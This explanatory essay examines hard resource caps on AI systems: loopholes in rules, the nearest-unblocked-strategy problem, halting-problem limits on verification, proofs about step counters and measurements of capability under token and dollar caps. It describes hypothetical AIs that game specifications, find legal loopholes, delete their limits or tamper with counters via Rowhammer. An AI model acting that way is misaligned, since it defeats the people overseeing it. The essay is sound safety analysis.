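The giant-paperclip loophole depends on the word "paperclip", and the spinning-Earth loophole depends on the word "day". An engineer could close both by using lower-level units. Replacing "a day" with "86,400 seconds" makes spinning the Earth pointless. If a paperclip weighs one gram, replacing "10,000 paperclips" with "10 kilograms of steel" rules out the giant ones.

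The AI might then switch to brass, so the engineer would have to limit the weight of everything that leaves the factory. This version is very hard to misread, but it would stop the factory from sending out more than 10 kilograms of rubbish and would allow 10 kilograms of explosives. Each revision makes the rule clearer but moves it further from what the engineer wanted.

An AI could get around a limit of N operations, just as it could a limit in other units, by deleting the rule or building another machine. Engineers therefore have to put the limit where the AI can't alter it and make it cover every machine the AI can reach.

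In a real example, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum fraction of its tonnage away from the battle, in ships serving as fuel tenders. Eurisko's methods led to the idea of using warships as the tenders, which worked well enough to prompt a change in the rules. The rules had set an exact fraction but did not limit what else a fuel tender could be.

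High-level rules have more of these gaps. One example in the same LessWrong discussion is the rule "don't murder". The paperclip AI could obey it and still stop people from interfering with the paperclips by encasing everyone in carbonite, a fictional material that keeps people alive but unable to move. Making the AI care about the rule would not help, because it could care deeply about not murdering people and still be willing to encase them.

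A longer list of rules might not help much either. If the ancient Romans had written one, they would have left out harmful radiation, which they did not know about, and slavery, which they practised. The list would also need exceptions, because it is sometimes right to disable a gunman. The commenter concludes that a complete set of rules, including exceptions, would have to contain the whole of human values. The rule "Use at most N operations" can be written without specifying harms, exceptions or human values. An operation counts towards the total whether the AI uses it to make paperclips or to design carbonite, although the rule does nothing to prevent either.

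One participant argued that limits on time and energy would be safe if they were part of the AI's goal. An AI whose goal was to compute as many digits of pi as possible within a fixed time would stop when the time ran out, however intelligent it was, because running over would mean failing. Another replied that the AI would try to get as close to the limit as possible and use extra resources to check how close it was. The checking would then need its own limit, and so on without end. This objection applies only if the limit excludes the resources used for checking. If a counter includes every operation on the machine, checking counts toward the same limit as everything else.

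A more serious difficulty is that a system searches for ways to achieve a target, while a constraint excludes some of those ways. One participant explained that the search will discard a plan that misses the target, but not necessarily one that gets around a constraint, and it may prefer that plan if it leads closer to the target. Another participant compared two businessmen who face a 50% tax. The one who wants only money looks for a legal tax shelter, while the one who also wants to support his country does not.

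Omohundro's slides, *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), count hardware limits among a system's internal constraints, not its preferences. A system with unsafe goals therefore still has a reason to defeat its cap, and the cap can hold "whatever the system wants" only if the people enforcing it can withstand its attempts to do so.

### Why banning bad plans one at a time tends to fail

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI alignment article on the website Arbital, describes a general version of this problem. Suppose a system judges plan X to be the best, and its developers add a penalty to exclude X. The next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the system probably chose the forbidden behaviour because it scored well by the system's own measure, so very similar behaviour is likely to score well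 too.

Arbital gives an example in which each ban on an AI's behaviour works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of something else. The AI's goal is to make people happy, and at first it organises files and tells jokes. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the developers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, a new drug not on the list of banned drugs, a separate machine to administer heroin, and paying people to do the job. After the developers exclude all of these, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

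The problem arises only when a system chooses plans by their results, the setting is too complicated for people to list every alternative, and the developers cannot define exactly what they value. Arbital contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where people can forbid the centre square and check that none of the others is nearly equivalent. Nobody can check every chemical that might be nearly equivalent to heroin.

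The wording of a cap on operations is simple. Any total is either above N or not, so the system can't find one that technically meets the limit but effectively exceeds it. But choosing among plans within the limit is as complicated as before. The cap alone would not make the AI go back to telling jokes, because deciding to give someone heroin takes little calculation.

A cap could still stop the list of bans from growing. In Arbital's story, the developers add computing power, and the AI finds new harmful plans as it becomes more capable. If its abilities stayed the same, the developers might eventually ban every harmful plan it could think of. Combining a cap with high-level rules would then have a benefit, but the benefit would disappear if the AI learned to use its operations more efficiently.

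Arbital recommends restricting an AI to approved types of plan instead of allowing every plan that isn't forbidden. Unlike a cap, this could exclude heroin. But someone would have to decide which types to approve and whether each new plan belonged to one of them, which brings back the problem of interpretation.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied on the same page that he did not expect people to build such systems. He thought an AI that maximises an explicit goal with penalties added for bad solutions looked "totally doomed" for many reasons. If he is right, the story is a good argument against that design but not against every high-level rule. *Chaining the evil genie* objects instead that developers need only make a loophole hard enough to exploit that the AI prefers another plan.

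Language models also make the carbonite example less convincing than it was in 2011. A current model can infer that someone who asks it not to murder people would also object to freezing them in carbonite. It is much less clear whether training reliably makes a model act on this, especially when it has strong reasons to do otherwise.

### Limiting the parts that engineers understand

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compares AI with engineering projects that have to work the first time. He worked at a firm whose engineers built a sensor package for a spacecraft that would fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as report a measurement at fixed intervals with noise below a set limit. He argues that nobody could write a similar specification for an AGI that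 founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did, because its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

Byrnes argues that prohibitions do not solve this problem. An AGI that obeys only the letter of a list will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules, but nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys the spirit of either.

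In a comment on the post, Troynikov suggests that engineers concentrate on the physical resources the AGI needs, which they know something about even though they may not know how it will build its company. They could limit the computing power, electricity or other measurable resources that each copy of a model uses, and the total for all copies. They could also build a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and has no network connection to the AI. The switch is far simpler than the AI, so engineers have a much better chance of making it reliable. They would also know when they were approaching conditions in which it would no longer work.

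A low-level rule also helps with another of Byrnes's worries, that an AI that behaves well in tests may behave badly in a new situation. He points out that a car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry track and fail in cold rain. An operation counter does the same job in tests and in new situations, because an addition counts the same whether it belongs to a chess program or to a plan for taking over a company. Engineers could therefore test the counter on ordinary software for years before relying on it. They would still have to test it against deliberate tampering, which ordinary software does not attempt.

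People have to decide when to use the switch, and Troynikov accepts that they may not know when. With a hard cap, the person who chooses N has to make the same judgement before seeing what the system does.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on which resource it limits. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* suggests that societies might one day use power supplies to slow or stop large AI systems. The post also notes that energy production is less concentrated than chip production, and that data centres can use private generators. Even a perfectly enforced limit on electricity, like a budget in dollars, would restrict compute only indirectly. If a new chip does twice as many operations with the same energy, the amount of computation allowed doubles without anyone breaking the rule.

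### What happens to precise rules in law

Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggests starting with the law, which already describes what a human Jeff Bezos may not do. Lawyers have long argued about how precise legal prohibitions should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to AI. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to follow a particular testing protocol.

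Rules give companies more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Principles adapt better to change and are useful when a regulator does not know what conduct would best achieve its aim. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. "Do not harm people" is close to the principles end, and "use at most N operations" is close to the rules end.

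For the most advanced AI, they recommend starting mainly with principles, supervising companies closely, and probably adding more rules over time. Their reasons are that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. These are also reasons to be wary of a hard cap, which requires someone to choose an exact number before people understand the risks well.

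But Schuett and colleagues' recommendation is about companies. A regulator can investigate a company that has breached a principle, hear its explanation and fine it. Regulators may be unable to do this with a machine that has already escaped human control, so a crude rule that stops the machine beforehand may be better than a well-judged principle that people can apply only afterwards. Schuett and colleagues accept that an approach that relies more on rules might be better if some of their assumptions are wrong.

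A low-level rule can fail even when its wording is clear. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. German designers responded with the "pocket battleship", which carried much heavier guns than other countries' cruisers of about the same official weight. Tons are as physical a unit as computing operations, and nobody needed to interpret the limit. But the Allies cared about fighting power, and the designers got more of it from each ton. Chip companies have similarly designed products to stay just under legal performance limits.

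The Germans also understated the weight of the ships, which were well over 10,000 tons. Better inspection could have caught this, but it could not have stopped designers from building a more powerful ship within the limit.

AI may make this kind of design easier. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues placed language models in simulated situations governed by historical regulations, with targets to achieve. Without instructions to look for loopholes, the models rediscovered 61.25% of those that people had already found and closed. When the researchers amended the rules, the models adjusted their methods to avoid the new wording, much as Arbital's article would predict.

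The experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model, so stronger models might find more loopholes. A limit of N operations gives a model far less wording to exploit than a tax code or a licensing scheme. But its definitions could still run to many pages, because they have to specify which machines count, who is responsible for them and when a task begins. A cap written to cover every case may lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

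In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says clear rules are crucial for preventing misuse of AI systems that work for governments. But it warns that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Training an AI to follow the law does not solve this problem, because using a gap in the law is legal by definition.

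Legal systems deal with such gaps partly by combining precise rules with vague ones. Many countries have detailed tax rules and a general rule that lets courts cancel the savings from an artificial arrangement. A developer could similarly set a fixed cap and let supervisors stop the system earlier if it seems to be defeating the cap's purpose. The supervisors would have to interpret that purpose, but the cap would still apply if they missed something.

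### Limiting a stand-in for danger

*Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* explains why people who want to restrict how intelligent AI becomes accept a limit on computing power instead. Intelligence is difficult to measure before there is a working system to test, while computing power is easy to measure. Since increasing an AI's general abilities should eventually require more computing power, limiting computing power also puts a rough limit on intelligence.

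This reasoning treats operations as a proxy for intelligence, and intelligence as a proxy for danger. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognised that better algorithms weaken the connection between operations and intelligence. The connection between intelligence and danger depends on what the system can affect. A mediocre system controlling a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that only checks mathematical proofs.

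Perfectly applying the rule "Do not harm people" would prevent every harmful act, which is what people want, whereas perfectly applying a cap would prevent only the operations after number N. But a machine can apply a cap almost perfectly, and nobody has a machine that can do the same for a rule against harm. A cap could also help with the high-level rule, since *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that limiting a program's memory and running time makes it possible in principle to decide whether the program is dangerous.

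Someone still has to choose N, and one option is a number that is almost certainly too low. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI, without claiming that a ninth would be dangerous. It argues that people should not try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky, because a limit that is too low hampers a few projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone.

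Few individuals would notice a limit of eight chips, since nine cost at least $270,000. An inspector could also enforce it without deciding what makes AI dangerous. But the authors do not expect AI to need enormous amounts of computing power forever, so even eight chips could eventually be too many.

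## What can be proved about a machine with bounded memory and running time?

A cap also changes what people can find out about a machine before they rely on it. For some simple questions about computer programs, no method works in every case, but the proofs of this don't apply to a capped machine because they require unlimited memory and time.

### The halting problem and the question of harm

The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

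*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain why no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. A librarian's catalogue states, for every book, whether the author will write a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what she reads, so the entry is wrong whatever it is. Similarly, if someone had a perfect halting checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer.

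Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result to harm. They suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker, which can determine whether running any given program will harm people. They then describe a program with two steps:

1. Run some other program, P, which cannot affect the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The program reaches step 2 only if P halts, so the harm checker's answer would also reveal whether P halts. No procedure can determine this for every P, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

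To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University disputes this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers need to understand one particular program, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. But CSER accepts that a system people could predict in principle may still be too complicated to predict in practice.

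Alfonseca and colleagues allow for a checker that is occasionally wrong. They also note that a problem that is undecidable in general can still have an answer for machines of any given size. Their example is the "busy beaver", a very simple abstract computer that writes as many symbols as it can on a blank, unlimited tape before stopping. The record machine with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps, while the best they cite with six takes more than 10^36,534. When they wrote, nobody had proved that about 40 of the five-state machines would run for ever. An online collaboration settled the last cases in 2024. A five-state machine takes only about 44 bits to describe, so even a tiny program can be very hard to analyse if its memory is unlimited.

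### How a cap changes the theory

A hard cap on running time removes the halting problem, because every program halts if a timer stops it after T steps. People can find out whether a program does some specified thing within the limit by running a copy in isolation for T steps and watching. In the two-step example, if P has not finished by step T, the machine never reaches the harmful part.

A cap on memory has a similar effect even without a timer. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n different states. If the machine is deterministic and isolated from outside influence, each state always leads to the same next state. Such a machine with three bits has eight states, so if it takes eight steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state. It will then repeat the same cycle for ever, so watching those eight steps is enough to predict everything it will do afterwards.

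The same reasoning works for n bits and 2^n steps, provided that n counts every bit in the machine that can change, including those inside the processor. It also covers a program that rewrites itself, because the program is part of the memory and rewriting it only moves the machine to another of the 2^n states.

The main obstacle to answering this question is the number of steps rather than memory. A copy of the machine and an n-bit counter of its steps take up only about twice as much memory as the machine itself. Melo and colleagues, by contrast, write that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it.

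A machine in everyday use receives input from outside, and each bit of input can double the number of cases to check. A message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, could take 2^8,000 forms. Random numbers count as input too, because the machine's earlier state does not determine them.

The cap also has to cover the whole system. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but it might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers set a maximum length. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues point out that this limit is not enough for an AI agent, in which another program calls the model repeatedly, because the agent may run forever even if every answer ends. They suggest using one counter for the entire run.

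Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that limits of this kind cannot provide a general guarantee. He relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds on all possible finite hardware. This matters because an AI that improves itself might end up on hardware that nobody checked.

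But the theorem applies only to hardware of unlimited size. If a cap of n bits holds, only finitely many machines fit within it, and a procedure could in principle check them all. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is therefore strongest against a cap that the system can escape.

### Why an answer in principle helps so little

A machine with 512 KiB of memory, about as much as a mid-1980s personal computer, has 4,194,304 bits. It can therefore be in up to 2^4,194,304 states, a number with more than 1.2 million digits.

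Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest designing systems with about 2^80 states instead. A computer that checked 10^17 states per second would need about 140 days to check them all. But a system with 2^80 states has only 80 bits of memory, or 10 bytes, which is too little to store "hello world". Making the checker a billion times faster would let it handle only about 30 more bits, or less than four bytes, in the same time.

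A finite problem can be too large to solve in practice. Gumbau Mezquita estimates that chess has about 10^44 positions, so 19 bytes are enough to identify any one of them. The best move in every position could in principle be calculated, but nobody can do the whole calculation. He also argues that, if a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computation is true, no fast method can check every finite machine.

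The hardest cases need not be typical. A program that counts to a million and stops is easy to understand however much memory the machine has. A tight cap on running time also helps, because someone who knows a program's exact input can check a billion-step run by executing all the steps. That amounts to running the program in isolation and reading the result before anyone acts on it. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on how secure the isolation is and on the judgment of the person who reads the result.

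Knowing what a machine will output is also not enough to determine whether the output is harmful. Suppose a check proves that a medical program, given a patient's records, will recommend a particular drug and dose. Whether that dose would hurt the patient depends on the patient's body, which a check of the machine's 2^n states does not cover.

Melo and colleagues assume that people already have a "judge", a program that takes any input and output and correctly decides whether the output is acceptable. The system could then test each output as it appeared and replace a bad one with a harmless default, so nobody would have to check every case in advance. This would work for any model that is certain to halt, so a time cap would be useful. But they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and a memory limit does not make that easier.

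They also propose that a system should have only about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one. The specialists would then know how a run could end, but not everything the system might do before it ends.

### Machines too small for fluent language

People might instead try to show that a machine is too small to hold a dangerous program. To cause serious harm, an AI would probably have to persuade people, manipulate its physical surroundings or take over other computers. Persuasion requires fairly fluent language, and manipulating the surroundings requires some ability to simulate them. The Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer with 64 KiB of memory, seems too small for either.

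| What the machine would store | Size in bytes | In 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) | In 512 KiB (524,288 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain list of 10,000 common English words | 75,880 | Does not fit | Fits |
| 20,000 words, with 100 one-byte numbers to represent the meaning of each | 2,000,000 | Room for 655 words | Room for 5,242 words |
| A cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules at the start and end of a simulation, at 36 bytes per molecule each time | 72,000 | Does not fit | Fits, up to 19 × 19 × 19 |

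These calculations prove only that certain ways of storing the data do not fit. If compression reduced the average word to three bytes, a list of 20,000 words would take up 60,000 bytes and fit into a Commodore 64, leaving almost no space for a program to use it. Representing meaning with 100 numbers per word is a convention in modern language software, and a different design might need fewer. A general proof would have to rule out every possible encoding of the language, including those nobody has invented.

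SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could hold a conversation about toy blocks, needed roughly 450 to 650 kilobytes. It knew fewer than 500 words and could discuss nothing but the blocks. This makes it plausible that 512 KiB is too small for fluent language. It is even more plausible that no program could make a single Commodore 64 dangerous. Nobody has proved either claim, though someone may eventually prove the first.

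The argument also does not cover taking over other computers, which may require neither fluent language nor a simulation. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long. A small machine on a network could use a program like that to obtain more memory elsewhere, and many small connected machines could store more than any one of them could alone. Even without a network, a program might use the computer's circuits as a crude radio transmitter, so a cautious operator would enclose the machine in metal to block radio signals.

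Added storage weakens the argument too. A disk drive that the computer controls effectively adds slow memory. A write-once disc makes less difference, as does a cassette recorder if a person has to press the buttons. The processor matters as well, because one with a language model built into its circuits could do a great deal with 64 KiB.

A small program is not necessarily safe. The instructions for training and running a language model would probably fit into 64 KiB. The small machine has no room for the data, but the same program could be dangerous on a larger computer. A limit of 512 KiB would also exclude nearly everything people now use AI for, since even a language model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 GB, about 15,000 times the limit.

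### Proving the limit instead of the behaviour

It is much easier to prove that a machine will obey a cap than to prove what it will do within the cap. Suppose a counter starts at N, each step of the program lowers it by one, and the machine stops when it reaches zero. Then at every moment:

steps taken + counter = N

The number of steps the machine has taken plus the value of its counter always equals N. At the start, the machine has taken no steps and the counter is at N. Each step adds one to the number of steps taken and subtracts one from the counter, so the sum stays the same. The counter never falls below zero, so the machine never takes more than N steps. This proof covers every program, however intelligent, and doesn't require listing the machine's states.

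Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to computing in general, well beyond the provably limited first system that Omohundro proposed in 2011. Programs would come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification, and the hardware would not run any program without a valid one. Some of the specifications they suggest are resource limits. A program might be unable to run after an expiry date, or a chip might need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that whoever issued the tokens could slow or stop the chip. They think such proofs would be valuable even before anyone can formally define "don't harm humans".

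They also argue that safety requires proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, they say, a safety property that has no proof must be able to fail, and a powerful malicious AI may find out how. This is right in principle for an isolated machine, since a complete list of its states would prove that none of them violates the property. But for a machine with 512 KiB of memory, the list could have 2^4,194,304 entries.

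The quick proof checking that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on also has a limit. The proof checker they mention is only 300 lines long, but its running time rises in proportion to the length of the proof, so checking is quick only for reasonably short proofs. Some systems may be safe even though no short proof of their safety exists.

Programs written with proof in mind are more likely to have short proofs. Engineers have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, though this took an enormous effort. Neural networks are much messier. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most approved systems will not be neural networks, and hope that AI can translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. Nobody has yet done this for a whole large language model. A proof about a step counter doesn't need this translation, because it doesn't depend on which program is running.

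Like the proofs in Omohundro's 2011 plan, though, it depends on an accurate model of the machine. It assumes that every step lowers the counter and that nothing else can change it. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in adjacent rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. If the counter were in one of those rows, a program might change it without having permission to write there.

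Tegmark and Omohundro describe research showing that a saboteur could add a hidden capacitor to a chip, which would open a back door once a rare instruction had gradually charged it. A proof based on the original design would still be valid for that design, but it would not cover the altered chip. Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is to protect the factory and track each chip after it leaves. They accept that their plan needs precise models of both the hardware and the attacker, and limits on the error from treating a physical device as a computation. They would also like proof that a device can detect every physically possible attack, which is a far more demanding goal than proving that a counter reaches zero.

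## How much capability does a cap remove?

A proof can show that a machine will stop after N steps, but so far only experiments can show what it can do in those steps. Board games are the simplest place to start. A game program examines possible moves and replies before it plays, and each position it examines is a node in a search tree. A researcher can cap the number of nodes exactly, change nothing else, and measure how much worse the program plays.

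### Search in board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones used DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The networks varied in size and length of training, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Matches between the snapshots gave each one a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results. Every network trained with a search of 64 nodes, and Jones then let some of the 9 × 9 players search from 1 to 512 nodes.

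Playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The same cut in search can therefore weaken a program a lot or hardly at all, depending on where on the curve the program starts.

More training could make up for less search. A network with ten times as much training computation needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one node. At that rate, about 200 times as much training would make up for a cut from 512 nodes to 1.

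AlphaZero's method explains how this can happen. The network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and training adjusts the network towards the improved moves. After many rounds, the network immediately suggests moves that it once needed a search to find. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training, and was surprised that one kind of computation could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. But a developer has to do the training only once and benefits from it in every later game.

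*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rises predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search only in Hex.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to make a network play chess without search. They collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of how good a move was. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the moves that might follow. It couldn't have memorised its games, because almost every new game soon reaches positions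 that were not in the training data.

The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but it did less well against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament in which two established engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, played both with and without search.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Chess puzzles solved |
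|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Without search, AlphaZero's rating fell by 478 points and Leela's by 440. Both drops are severe, since a player rated 440 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 7% of the possible points in games between them. But Leela without search was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with it. A ban on search meant to keep chess programs well below AlphaZero's full strength would therefore have worked on AlphaZero but not on Leela. The two engines differ in their networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one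 improvement.

Much of the searchless network's skill comes from search done earlier. Stockfish's estimates took the equivalent of a single search running continuously for about 8,864 days, and a cap on the options examined during play would not cover any of that computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network from the Leela project that finds a famous king walk first played by the grandmaster Nigel Short. Training can put into a network at least some of the long-term plans that a limit on search might be expected to remove.

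A program's strength also depends on how it divides its budget. Stockfish was rated 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Its rating rose to 2935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds among the moves in any proportion. A time cap would not have distinguished between the two versions.

### Tokens and reasoning effort

Language models spend more computation on a problem mainly by writing more tokens. They reason at length, run commands, read the results and try again. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much this helps with hacking. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

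Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Within the range tested, halving a cap from 50 million tokens to 25 million would therefore lower the success rate by about as many points as halving it from 2 million to 1 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

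A token cap affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so a twentyfold cut in tokens reduced the length sevenfold. AISI also estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A token cap is therefore much better suited to preventing harms that take weeks of sustained work than harms that take a few minutes.

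The effect also differs between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The models could submit many answers to each task, and in half the attempts they learned whether each answer was right.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
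|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

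The last column converts the gains to a common scale, because the budgets grew by very different factors. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times as many tokens. The gain on TerminalBench also appears small, but its budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The figure of 9.2 is extrapolated from that small increase, so it is only a rough guide. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because it is based on 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

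The effect of changing a token budget depends on the starting point. On SWE-Bench Pro, a cap of 16 million tokens would have left the models' performance almost unchanged compared with 30 million. But AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%, so a much lower cap would have noticeably reduced performance.

Extra tokens help more when a model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were right, and 8.3 when they did not. AISI likewise finds that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. A token cap would therefore probably restrict hacking more than it would restrict medical advice or other work where the model gets little feedback.

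Reasoning effort matters too. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2* gives SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 a score of 35 on low effort, 43 on medium and 44 on both higher settings, in an index that combines several tests. Most of the loss came in the step from medium to low. (The company's profile of the model, *Grok 4.6*, lists 31 for the highest setting, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.)

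Reducing a model's reasoning before each step does not always reduce the total computation it uses. When ARC Prize tested Astra with its reasoning preserved between turns, the games cost $17,332 at the highest effort and $23,457 with effort set to "none". At the lower setting, Astra apparently used less computation on each move but more over the whole game. A cap meant to limit total computation therefore has to apply to the whole task.

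### Money and repeated attempts

Astra's work on the Erdős conjectures shows how a spending cap affects results on individual problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the cost of every solution Astra found, both in the official test, which had a $300 limit, and in later attempts with larger budgets.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
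| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In the official test, Astra solved problem 74 for $218 and problem 126 for $247. A cap of $200 would have prevented both solutions, even though Astra solved each problem for less another time. A cap near the cost of a solution therefore lowers the chance of success without eliminating it.

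Further spending led to few more solutions. The official test of Astra cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved three more problems. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no solutions. Models also differed in how much they could do under the same dollar limit. Epoch AI tested four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, with the same $300 per problem, and they solved none.

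Astra's failure to solve the other problems was weak evidence that they were beyond AI. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by proofs in a collection of more than 700 that OpenAI had released that month.

A dollar cap that is tight in one field can also be loose in another. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. The $300 cap that ended nearly all of Astra's attempts at these conjectures would not have stopped any of those hacking attempts.

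### Memory

Limiting a model's context window does not necessarily limit how much work it can do. Some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested had context windows of only 200,000 tokens, yet they processed up to 30 million tokens on a single task, 150 times as many. They could do this because the software replaced older messages with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without the summaries, the same context window would have limited them to much shorter tasks.

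Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 likewise depended on whether the software preserved its reasoning or only its notes. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, using short lines of code-like symbols for object positions, game rules and the order of planned moves. This packed more information into each token, so a memory cap stated in tokens would not strictly limit how much a model can remember. The notes were still a poor substitute for the full reasoning. On games that Astra solved under both set-ups, it used 49% fewer tokens and took little more than a quarter of the time when its reasoning was preserved.

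Part of Astra's loss may come from working in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation and to summarise the conversation when it grows too long. A model trained with notes alone might have scored better under the same limit, just as a StarCraft player trained at low speed might have lost less from being slow. Testing a cap on a model that trained without it therefore probably overstates how much capability the cap would remove from a model trained under it.

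A memory cap also has to cover files. In another set-up, Astra could write and run programs while it played. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a maze solver, a program to model the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Programs like these preserve the results of earlier work even if the model itself retains nothing.

### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

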